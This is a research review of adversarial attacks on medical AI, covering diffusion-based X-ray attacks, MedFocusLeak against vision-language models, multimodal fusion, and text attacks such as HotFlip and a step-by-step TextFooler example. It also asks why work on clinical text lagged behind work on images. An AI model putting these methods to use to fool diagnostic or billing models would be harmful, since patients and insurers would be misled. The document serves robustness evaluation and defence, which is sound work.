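In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) went beyond pixel noise by redrawing each X-ray with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The attacker adjusts the generator's text prompt until the classifier makes an error. One classifier's AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 0.79 to 0.39 under this attack and to 0.45 under projected gradient descent. A second classifier, a ResNet, seemed robust to projected gradient descent, which lowered its AUC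 only from 0.76 to 0.75, but the new attack lowered it to 0.56.

That apparent robustness may be due to a poorly tuned attack, since Ma and colleagues had used the same method to reduce another ResNet's accuracy to 0% with very small changes to the images. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the altered images in a test covering several diseases. For the other 26.2% of images in that test, the redrawing may have changed the correct answer.

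Pal and colleagues' defences recovered little of the lost performance. In the multi-disease test, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.80 on clean images to 0.44 under the diffusion attack. Compressing the images raised it to 0.46, and the most intensive adversarial training to 0.54.

A defence can also weaken when a model is used at another hospital. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested this on CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Adversarially trained models kept their high accuracy on unaltered images from a hospital absent from the training data. But their certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size will alter the answer, was lower on those images than on images from the training hospitals.

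### Vision-language models

Newer systems, called vision-language models, take an image and a written question and answer in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models with 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. Their method, MedFocusLeak, marks the part of the image that matters for diagnosis, leaves it untouched, and adds noise to ten patches of the background. It uses four freely available image models to adjust the noise so that the image's internal representation moves closer to that of a false diagnosis. It also adjusts the noise to draw the model's attention from the lesion to the background. The researchers then gave the altered images to the six target models without using those models' internals.

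An LLM scored how far each answer had shifted toward a wrong but plausible diagnosis, with higher scores meaning a more successful attack. Two general open models, InternVL and Qwen, scored 0.79 and 0.75. Two models that reason in steps before answering scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro just under 0.5 and MedVLM-R1, a small medical model, at 0.39. The published figures for GPT-5, the sixth target, conflict.

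Reasoning may have helped, but two models are too few to show that, especially since they differ from the others in size and design. The main comparison also has no scores for unaltered images, so ordinary misdiagnoses could account for some of the attacks' apparent success. The noise budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit, and at 4/255 the score for Qwen fell to 0.43. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro now have successors, so the results may not apply to the latest models.

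### Altering images and text in the same system

Most of this work used different models and tasks for images and text, so it cannot show which is easier to attack. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* by attacking both the image and text inputs to one system. They used 3,999 records from Indiana University, each with two chest X-rays and a written report, and the system had to classify each patient as normal or abnormal.

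They combined an image network with a BERT-type model in three ways. The first merged the two models' internal features before making a decision ("early fusion"). The second let each model decide separately and learned how much weight to give each decision ("late fusion"). The third added the two models' outputs ("ensemble"). The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

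| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Image: projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Text: synonyms | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Text: half the words deleted | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Both: image attack and synonyms | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

Mozhegova and colleagues concluded that combining inputs makes a system more robust, which their results support for most of the image attacks but not for text. Under projected gradient descent, the score of the image network alone fell to 0, while the scores for early and late fusion barely changed. After the synonym attack, the language model alone scored 37.3, better than the 33.0 for late fusion.

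Synonyms did more damage than the image attack in two of the systems and less in the third, so the experiment does not show that text is the more fragile input. The difference probably depends on which input each system relied on. The text included the radiologist's own findings and conclusions, such as "No acute pulmonary disease", which almost state the answer. A system that learns how to combine its inputs is likely to rely more on such a report than on the X-ray, and corrupting the report will then do more harm. The ensemble could not learn to favour the text, and it was the only system whose performance collapsed when the image changed.

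The attacks also differed in strength, although no common scale exists for comparing a pixel budget of 8/255 with replacing 20% or 40% of the words. The image changes were almost invisible, whereas some of the synonyms made the reports nonsensical. In one altered report the lungs "are authorize" and another phrase describes part of the chest as "unmortgaged", both apparently substitutes for "clear". A radiologist might also have been unable to classify the patient from that text alone.

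## Why is a valid adversarial test harder to build for medical text?

A valid adversarial test changes the input without changing the correct answer. Small pixel changes to an image usually meet this condition. For text, an attack has to search among discrete words for edits that fool the model, and someone then has to show that those edits don't change the correct answer. Replacing "clear" with "unmortgaged" in an X-ray report, for example, may fool a model, but it is not a valid test because the two words are synonyms only when describing property. Researchers working on general language had workable search methods by 2017, but checking that the correct answer is unchanged is still difficult, especially in medicine.

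### From gradients to words

A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. BioBERT, a BERT-type model trained on biomedical papers, uses 768 numbers for each word or part of a word. An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, just as they could with the pixels of an image, but turning the result back into text is difficult.

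Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "warfarin" is (0.50, 0.20) and the vector for "heparin", another anti-clotting drug, is (0.80, 0.60). If the gradient at "warfarin" is (+2, −1), a fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.05 moves the vector to (0.55, 0.15). No word has that vector, and the nearest word is still "warfarin".

HotFlip, a white-box attack from 2017, uses the gradient to compare whole words instead. For each possible replacement, it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two words' vectors to estimate how much the swap would raise the loss. Going from "warfarin" to "heparin" changes the vector by (+0.30, +0.40), so the estimate is 2 × 0.30 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.20. The estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient describes the loss close to the original word, and the replacement may be far from it. It also doesn't measure whether the new word means the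 same thing. HotFlip needs separate rules for that, and as Moradi and Samwald describe them, the two words must have similar vectors and the same part of speech.

Limiting the size of the change is also hard. Xian and colleagues note that tests often limit Euclidean distance for images and edit distance (the number of single-character changes) for text, but that these limits do not guarantee realistic examples. Edit distance also reflects medical meaning poorly. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) is only two edits from "hypertension" (high blood pressure), while "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" are spelled very differently even though they mean the same thing.

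### A word-substitution attack, step by step

Black-box attacks can avoid gradients altogether. A well-known example is TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) and which Moradi and Samwald adapted to biomedical text. It needs only the model's confidence scores, and it works as a search:

1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "after".
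2. Take the highest-ranked word and list the words with the most similar vectors.
3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech, since it would probably break the grammar.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Discard it if a separate model, which scores sentence similarity, rates the new sentence as too different from the original.
5. Send the surviving sentences to the target model. If one of them changes the answer, stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

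Suppose a model decides whether a sentence reports a side effect of a drug. It answers yes to "The patient developed a severe rash after taking amoxicillin", with a confidence of 0.94. The scores in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Confidence without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| rash | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| amoxicillin | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| developed | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| taking | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| severe | 0.91 | 0.03 |
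| patient | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The attack first tries to replace "rash". Its nearest neighbours might be "eruption", "erythema" (reddening of the skin), "itchy" and "fever". The part-of-speech filter removes "itchy", which is an adjective, and the similarity filter removes "fever". "Eruption" lowers the model's confidence to 0.68 and "erythema" to 0.74, so the answer is still yes. The attack keeps "eruption" and tries to replace "amoxicillin" next. Two other antibiotics pass the filters. "Doxycycline" lowers the confidence to 0.57. "Ampicillin" lowers it to 0.46, and the answer changes to no. The attack stops after 11 queries with the sentence "The patient developed a severe eruption after taking ampicillin."

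The correct answer is still yes, so this is a valid adversarial example for a model that detects side effects. But ampicillin and amoxicillin are different drugs. If the model were filling in the patient's allergy list, the same edit would change the correct answer, even though the attack would run the same way.

The search itself takes little compute. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, John Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded on 91.1% of a set of film reviews, using an average of 77 queries per review. A genetic algorithm, which combines and improves many altered versions at once, succeeded on 95.0% but needed about 3,226 queries per review.

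### An acute heart attack and a severe one

The word vectors in step 2 largely determine which words count as synonyms. TextFooler normally uses vectors from earlier work, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. Moradi and Samwald used vectors trained on PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. These cover medical vocabulary, but vectors of this type are based on the words that appear around each word, so words with related or even opposite meanings can have similar vectors.

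One of Moradi and Samwald's published examples illustrates the risk. The inference task was to label a second statement as entailment (it follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The first statement was "EKG exhibited ST elevation inferiorly and Nuclear MIBI showed lateral wall defect", and the second was that the patient had "an acute STEMI". An EKG records the heart's electrical activity, and nuclear MIBI is a scan of blood flow in the heart muscle. A STEMI is a heart attack that raises part of the EKG trace, called the ST segment. The correct label was entailment.

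The attack turned "ST elevation" into "ST increase", "defect" into "deficiency" and "acute STEMI" into "severe STEMI". BioBERT then answered "neutral". Moradi and Samwald count this as an error because they consider the replacements synonyms that preserve the meaning.

A clinician might disagree, because in medicine "acute" describes timing and "severe" describes degree. The EKG finding supports a heart attack that is happening now, but the statement gives no measure of how bad it is. On that reading, a severe STEMI does not follow from the findings, and neutral is the right answer. "ST elevation" is also a fixed term, which gives STEMI its name, and "ST increase" is not. The original label is defensible too, because a reader could probably guess what "ST increase" meant and might regard every STEMI as severe. But an example on which clinicians could reasonably differ is weak evidence that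 the model failed.

Other researchers treat severity as part of the diagnosis. When Ghosh and colleagues attacked vision-language models, they told the LLM that scored the results to give high marks for altering a diagnostic detail, such as changing "mild stenosis" to "severe stenosis" (a narrowing, for instance of a blood vessel). That is a bigger change than from "acute" to "severe", but it concerns the same kind of information.

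The similarity filter in step 4 should catch such changes. Moradi and Samwald used a version of BioBERT as the filter, but they found in their own tests that BioBERT's similarity scores became much less accurate on altered sentences, so the filter had the same weakness as the models they were testing.

Invalid examples can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and an attack changes its answer to 40 of them. If the edits changed the correct answer to 15 of those 40, the model may have been right to change its answer on all 15, so between 25 and 40 of the changed answers are real failures. Some edits may also have changed the correct answer to the other 60 questions, in which case the test wrongly counts the model's unchanged answers as successes. Overcounting failures is probably the larger problem. The attack keeps trying replacements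 until the model's answer changes, and a replacement that alters the meaning is likely to change it, so the search favours invalid examples.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes correcting the attack success rate to an estimated "real" rate, which counts an attack only if the model changes its label and a reader would accept that the altered sentence keeps its original meaning. If an attack changes the label on 80% of sentences and readers accept half of those, the real rate is 40%.

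### Negation, doses, sides and abbreviations

A short word or a single digit can determine the answer in a clinical note, whereas a film review may remain recognisably positive despite a few wrong synonyms.

Negation is the most obvious case. Notes often list what a patient does not have, and removing "no" or "denies" reverses the finding. People also do not always agree on whether a sentence negates something. In *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, physicians and a non-medical expert agreed on 87.4% of the sentences that contained a typical negating expression. In 72% of the disagreements, one of them had marked the sentence as ambiguous. They agreed on all 95 sentences without such an expression.

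Adding one character turns "10 mg" into "100 mg". This doesn't change the answer to a question about what the drug treats, but it could reverse the answer to whether the prescription is safe. An attack that limits only the number of edited characters would allow this edit in both cases.

The side and location of a lesion matter in the same way. *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management*, which deals with a form of acute lung failure, used an LLM to change one or two details in lung scan reports, for example moving a lesion from "bilateral upper lobes" to "right lower lobe", to make its model more sensitive to such differences. The paper calls the altered reports adversarial, but the edits were meant to change the meaning, and it notes that such small edits could describe an entirely different disease. Two radiologists reviewed 500 of the reports and found over 95% clinically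 coherent. A reviewer who checks only whether an altered report sounds plausible would therefore miss many changes of meaning.

The meaning of a medical abbreviation often depends on context. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) shortened "shortness of breath" to "SOB" and "chest pain" to "CP", using lists from Wikipedia and other websites. A clinician would understand both in a note about breathing trouble, but "CP" can also mean cerebral palsy. Expanding abbreviations is riskier, because "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. For synonyms, the researchers used software that finds words used in similar ways, and in one sentence it replaced "procedure" with "therapy".

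A year earlier, Araujo and colleagues had also described finding an equivalent synonym for a medical term as challenging. They replaced only the names of chemicals and diseases.

### How people judge altered text

The best evidence on whether attacks preserve meaning comes from general-language text, mostly film and business reviews. Morris and colleagues asked people to compare original and altered reviews and rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's edits and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm's, both below Morris and colleagues' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

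They then made TextFooler's filters stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, setting the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and adding a grammar checker. The target in each case was a BERT model.

| Texts | Meaning rating: original filters | Meaning rating: stricter filters | Attack success: original filters | Attack success: stricter filters |
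|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI inference | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI inference | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, the low success rates may understate how vulnerable the models are. A sentence can keep its meaning and still score below 0.98, so the stricter filters probably rejected some valid examples along with the invalid ones. In the two inference rows, which are the closest to the STEMI example, the choice of filter changed the success rate by at least 80 points.

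Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested label preservation more directly. They recruited 378 people to label over 3,000 reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were originals, and the rest had been altered using nine attacks. Readers labeled 88.78% of the originals correctly but only 71.86% of the altered reviews. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals.

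When readers judged whether altered film reviews were positive or negative, they were right only 55.4% of the time for two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, which is little better than guessing. For TextFooler they were right 85.9% of the time, not significantly worse than for the original reviews. But the average rating for how well TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning was only 2.47 out of 4. Readers could still tell praise from criticism after the details had changed. A medical question often depends on those details, so a good result on film reviews is weak evidence that an attack would be valid on clinical notes.

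Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of altered words did not affect whether readers chose the correct label. Limiting how many words an attack may change, a common perturbation budget for text, therefore does not ensure that the original label still fits the altered text.

Two other studies differ on how often altered texts keep their original label. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, crowd workers judged the sentiment or offensiveness of 5,581 altered texts, and 67.6% had kept their label. *SemAttack* (2022) reports that people were 93.9% accurate on altered Yelp reviews, only 2% below their score on unaltered ones. The SemAttack result comes from a small sample, and the developers were testing their own attack, but it suggests that some methods preserve labels much better than others.

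Having people write the attacks may not help much. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to change words in reviews until a classifier made a mistake, with feedback from the classifier after each change. The workers needed far less computation than attack algorithms, but they were no better than the best algorithms at producing natural text that kept the sentiment of the original reviews.

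### What happens when clinicians check

Medical text has to be checked by people with clinical training, whereas film reviews can be checked cheaply by readers with no special knowledge. Dyrmishi and colleagues hired 200 participants through a crowdsourcing site to check film reviews and paid them £3 per questionnaire, or about £600 in total. The participants' level of English made no difference to how well they chose the label.

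Moradi and colleagues gave 50 altered samples of clinical and biomedical text to ten people who had a medical degree or were studying for one. Thirty samples had typing errors, abbreviations, repeated words or wrong verb forms, and the majority judged that 87% of these kept their meaning. The other 20 had deleted words, added or removed negations, changed word order, or words replaced with synonyms. Only 30% of these kept their meaning, while 25% had a different meaning and 40% no longer made sense. The 30% is not an estimate for synonyms alone, because the group included negation changes, which are supposed to change the meaning, and 20 samples are too few for a separate estimate.

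Before testing any models, Moradi and colleagues checked the samples from the four riskier methods by hand, correcting labels and discarding nonsense. This took so long that they stopped at 200 samples per method on each of four datasets, or 3,200 in total. One of those datasets has 6,293 test examples. Moradi and Samwald's larger study of adversarial attacks, which came out three months later, relied on automatic filters.

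A more recent check shows that clinicians may disagree about whether an edit changes the correct answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) altered medical examination questions using fixed rules, such as changing the patient's age, negating a symptom or swapping "mild" and "severe". Two board-certified clinicians judged 197 of the altered questions. They never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the correct answer, and the paper reports that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible.

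That 98.5% includes questions that one or both clinicians found ambiguous. Both judged the answer unchanged for only 60.4% of the questions. One clinician saw no change in 88.3% and the other in 61.9%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed even less on whether the altered questions were medically valid (kappa 0.18). One rejected 5.6% as invalid and the other 26.9%.

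The multiple-choice format may also have helped the original answers stay correct after the questions were edited. One edit changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about which drug prevents it. These are different diseases, but acetazolamide is arguably still the best of the four options. An edit that changes a question's meaning would be less likely to leave the answer unchanged if the model had to write its answer in full.

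Adding more experts would not necessarily settle such cases. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians compared discharge notes, and pairs of physicians preferred the same note 62% to 74% of the time. An LLM judge agreed with individual physicians 46% to 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The physicians were rating quality, which is more a matter of taste than whether an edit changes a diagnosis, and the judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model. Still, a research team would need to test an LLM against clinicians before using it in their place.

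### How much of the gap this explains

Text is discrete, which can help explain why attacks on text came later than attacks on images. Researchers had effective image attacks by 2013. Moradi and Samwald call a 2017 reading-comprehension study the first on text attacks, but Morris and colleagues list a word-substitution attack from 2016 and several more from 2017.

A lack of general attack methods cannot explain why adversarial testing of medical text trailed that of other text. Those methods were already two or three years old when the first study of adversarial clinical notes appeared in 2019. By 2020, two free software libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack, offered ready-made versions, and Moradi and Samwald used both.

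Medical text, however, adopted these methods after a shorter delay than medical imaging did. The first attacks on medical text came about three years after those on general text, while the first attacks on medical images came in 2018, about five years after those on general images. The two fields differ more in how many studies followed.

The difficulty of preserving labels could account for some of that, because clinicians have to check altered notes and may disagree about them.

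Researchers often published attacks on general text with few or no human judges. Of the 15 attack papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, three used no human judges and eight used between two and six. TextFooler's developers used two. Biomedical researchers could have done the same, and some did. They could also have tested typing errors, which seldom change the meaning and need little expert review, but only a handful of studies did so before 2023. The need for expert checking therefore better explains why the early studies used small samples and doubtful synonyms than why there were so few studies.

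## Do data access, deployment and research incentives explain the delay?

A team that wants to attack a model that processes clinical notes needs notes, and hospitals seldom release them. Medical images are easier to get. In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced ChestX-ray8, a set of 108,948 chest X-rays from 32,717 patients, and the NIH later put an enlarged version online for anyone to download. The researchers had labeled the images with software that searched radiologists' written reports for disease names, but the NIH released the images and labels without the reports.

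### Access to clinical notes

Removing a patient's identity from an X-ray is fairly simple, because the name and date of birth are usually in known fields of the file or in a corner of the picture. In a clinical note, they can appear in any sentence, along with the names of relatives, employers and towns.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV-Note* how they removed identifying details from 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. They ran a rule-based program and a neural network over the notes and removed everything that either one flagged. In earlier work, the method caught 99.9% of identifying details in radiology reports. At that rate, if each report contained just one such detail, about 2,300 would remain. Johnson and colleagues write that the cost and complexity of removing these details are often the major barrier to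 creating datasets of clinical text, and that the lack of shared text has slowed research.

The notes are part of MIMIC, a family of hospital datasets distributed by the online repository PhysioNet. To get them, a researcher must register as a credentialed user, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to share access or try to identify patients.

Access affected which texts researchers attacked. Araujo and colleagues took their two tasks from a benchmark of ten biomedical datasets. They used only public data because, they explain, not all medical resources are open. The named entity recognition data came from 1,500 PubMed research articles. They acknowledge that spelling mistakes are unusual in medical sources, so their misspelling attacks would have been more realistic on clinical notes. According to Chang and colleagues, Raja and Tuwani's typing-error attack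 on diagnosis coding relied on health workers often writing notes in a hurry.

It is less clear that restricted access reduced the number of studies, because plenty of biomedical text was already open. In 2020, Araujo and colleagues named four public datasets. Teams could have attacked models on any of them without applying for permission, but few did.

The access rules also did not stop researchers from using clinical notes to build models. One of the two BERT models that Araujo and colleagues tested was trained partly on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release that clinical NLP researchers used widely, according to Johnson and colleagues. A team with permission to train a model on those notes could also have used them to attack it.

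Medical imaging researchers also face data restrictions. In *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) describe radiology data as hard to obtain, scattered across hospitals and subject to privacy laws in Europe, the United States and Singapore. They add that most available image datasets are too small and too uniform to train robust models. An adversarial test needs less data because it requires only a working classifier and some test images, and a single open dataset can supply both.

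Balendran and colleagues say research has concentrated on images because adversarial attacks aim to keep the input looking the same to a person, which suits images and heart tracings better than tables of patient data. Their explanation does not mention data access.

Privacy rules are therefore a documented obstacle to research on clinical notes, as Araujo and colleagues' choice of data directly shows. These rules do less to explain the shortage of studies on biomedical text as a whole.

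### Sending notes to outside models

Testing became even harder with LLMs because the most capable ones run on their developers' machines, whereas researchers could run a BERT-type model on their own computers. A word-substitution attack may send the model dozens of altered versions of each text, and with a commercial LLM, every version of a patient's note would go to an outside company.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) states that the data agreement prohibits researchers from pasting MIMIC data into ChatGPT or sending it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the company's models. The notice suggests alternatives, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, provided researchers opt out of having Microsoft staff review the data.

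A second notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is more cautious. It repeats the prohibition and strongly recommends running LLMs locally. Any cloud service that researchers use must not keep the data, train on it or let people review it. Researchers have to verify this themselves, and PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may keep data in internal logs or temporary copies. PhysioNet no longer recommends any particular company.

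A team that follows the main recommendation can test only models it can download, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones. It also can't freely publish its altered notes, because the restrictions also cover datasets derived from MIMIC.

These notices can't explain the gap that existed by early 2023, since they concern LLMs and the first dates from April of that year. They may help explain why many later studies altered examination questions, which researchers can send to any service. The rules also cover MIMIC's chest X-rays, so a team attacking a commercial vision-language model with those images has the same problem. But that team can switch to open X-rays, while a team working on discharge summaries has fewer substitutes.

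### Products that the FDA reviews

Researchers may also have attacked images first because hospitals were buying software that reads them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices, including software, that it has authorised and that use AI. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology.

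Other counts give a similar share. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology devices out of 1,524 authorised up to the end of March 2026. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts 59 out of 86 for the next three months. Together these make 1,223 out of 1,610, again 76%, although radiology's share in those last three months was lower, at 69%.

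The share of products that analyse images is probably above 76%, because the FDA sorts devices by medical specialty and lists software for retinal photographs or tissue slides outside radiology. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth had been concentrated in "image-rich diagnostic specialties".

Products that process text are harder to count, because the list does not classify devices by the type of data they read. The FDA says it will look for ways to tag devices that use LLMs or other foundation models. It also warns that the list is incomplete, since staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in authorisation documents. However, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. By that account, no authorised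 device wrote text with an LLM, but some may have used a BERT-type model only to label text.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools that interpret X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sales. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from November, describes one of the latest. These tools produce text, but their main input is an image, so attacks developed for image classifiers remain relevant to them.

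### Text software outside device review

Many text products never go through FDA review. Under US law, software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added exclusions. One covers administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. Another covers some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. Software that analyses a medical image doesn't qualify for the second exclusion, so the law puts more image products than text products under review.

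A program that drafts notes from recorded consultations or suggests billing codes can therefore usually stay outside device review, while one that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray can't. MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots are also outside the FDA's remit, even though people use them for health questions. One lawyer told the publication that companies were concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA clarified its requirements for generative AI. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness advice and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

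The FDA refused in April 2026 to exempt certain radiology programs from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency cited varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use.

Draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025 lists adversarial examples, which it calls "model evasion", and data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to AI devices. The draft does not specify which attacks to test or a minimum score, and it does not distinguish between images and text.

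The rules for generative devices are less developed. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* introduces an August 2026 discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no policy. MedTech Dive reports that the paper proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, partly because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. But a good examination result would be poor evidence of robustness. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that standard benchmarks often miss attacks, and that a model trained on poisoned data can score about as well as a clean one.

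The timing is evidence against regulation as a cause of the early gap. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first AI system to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. The first two preprints on attacking medical image classifiers came out the same month, almost seven years before the draft guidance on model evasion. The researchers attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, and may have been anticipating products rather than responding to them.

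FDA review does not guarantee extensive testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. If makers can sell a device without that evidence, there is little reason to assume that authorisation leads to adversarial research.

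Imaging may instead lead in both products and research for the same reason. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, attributes radiology's dominance to how well deep learning suits image-based diagnosis. Good image classifiers would have attracted both companies and researchers looking for models to attack. Imaging devices do dominate the FDA list, but it is conjecture that this influenced what researchers chose to study. Researchers could also reasonably have turned to text software that no regulator checks, since it has a greater need for independent tests.

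### Fraud through images, notes and billing codes

Researchers who propose an attack usually have to explain why anyone would carry it out. For medical images, Finlayson and colleagues suggested insurance fraud, giving the example of a dermatologist who alters photographs to get surgery approved. Similar fraud is possible with text, but the person committing it often has a simpler option. The cases below are hypothetical.

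| What the fraudster alters | With an adversarial example | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photograph | Add faint noise so that a classifier labels a benign mole malignant | Submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma |
| Clinical note | Reword a truthful note so that a coding model picks a better-paid code | Record a symptom that the patient never had |
| Billing codes | Choose between equally correct codes so that a claims model approves payment | Bill for a treatment that never took place |

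The last method is called phantom billing, which Chang and colleagues describe as a typical health care fraud. They also cite a US case with 193 defendants, including 76 medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses. A false claim of this kind is not an adversarial example, because the model that approves it may be working correctly on untrue information.

A dishonest doctor can lie in a note with a few keystrokes, but making a convincing false image requires another patient's file or some skill with software. Adversarial noise therefore helps the doctor more with images than adversarial wording does with notes, which could be one reason the fraud argument caught on in imaging. But careful rewording still has an advantage over lying, because an investigator will find it harder to prove fraud if every statement in the note is true.

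Attackers also have a financial motive to target text models. Insurers pay according to billing codes, which coders assign from clinical notes, so a successful attack on a coding model could affect payment directly. If the prospect of fraud had determined what researchers studied, diagnosis coding should have been one of the first targets, yet hardly anyone had attacked it by 2023.

Fraud is not the only motive that Chang and colleagues consider:

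- **Patients** might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. They rarely have access to a hospital's AI, but with telemedicine they supply some of its data.
- **Health workers** can usually send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and they control the inputs. They might want to justify unnecessary treatment.
- **Insurers and similar organisations** may have the most money at stake but little access, so they would probably need a partner.
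- **Cybercriminals** can exploit old hospital software to steal records, demand a ransom or corrupt training data.

Patients and health workers have at least as much opportunity to attack text as images. Patients type their own symptoms into online forms, and clinicians write the medical notes, but an attacker who wants to change an X-ray has to access the file after the scanner produces it.

The financial incentive for health care fraud is well documented, but the idea that it steered researchers towards images is conjecture. There is good reason to doubt it, because billing relies on notes and codes.

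### Security researchers and biomedical researchers

Chang and colleagues describe a disconnect between the security and biomedical communities, which assume different attackers and study different technology. They say biomedical interest in generative AI has grown since 2020, while security researchers have largely overlooked its risks to health care.

Security researchers and clinicians often mean different things by an attack. Security research assumes an attacker with a goal and a certain level of access to the model. Araujo and colleagues instead used misspellings that imitate careless typing. A security reviewer may consider these too weak an attack, while a clinician may doubt that anyone with full access to a model's parameters would use it to change a diagnosis.

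Security researchers' assumptions about attackers can fit hospitals poorly. Most early studies of chest X-rays considered only attackers with full access to the model, but Chang and colleagues expect health workers to have only black-box access.

After their survey, Chang and colleagues ran experiments in areas that they considered under-explored, but none of these experiments altered a clinical note. One attacked BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text. They assumed a malicious service provider with full access, perhaps helping clinicians to defraud insurers. On 100 images that the model had classified correctly, projected gradient descent at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 5%. They added noise only to the images and kept the text prompt fixed. The other experiments used heart tracings, intensive-care measurements and abdominal scans.

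They made this choice because they thought earlier work had covered images and text extensively. They did note one gap in text research, which was that no study had examined data poisoning in diagnosis coding, and suggested that this was because researchers could not get suitable training data.

A lack of contact between research communities would slow work on images too, so it explains the lag only if it slowed work on text more. It plausibly did. Many medical imaging specialists already used computer vision methods and took part in that field's conferences, where deep-learning attacks first became popular. Research on adversarial biomedical text was scattered across several fields, and researchers often missed one another's papers.

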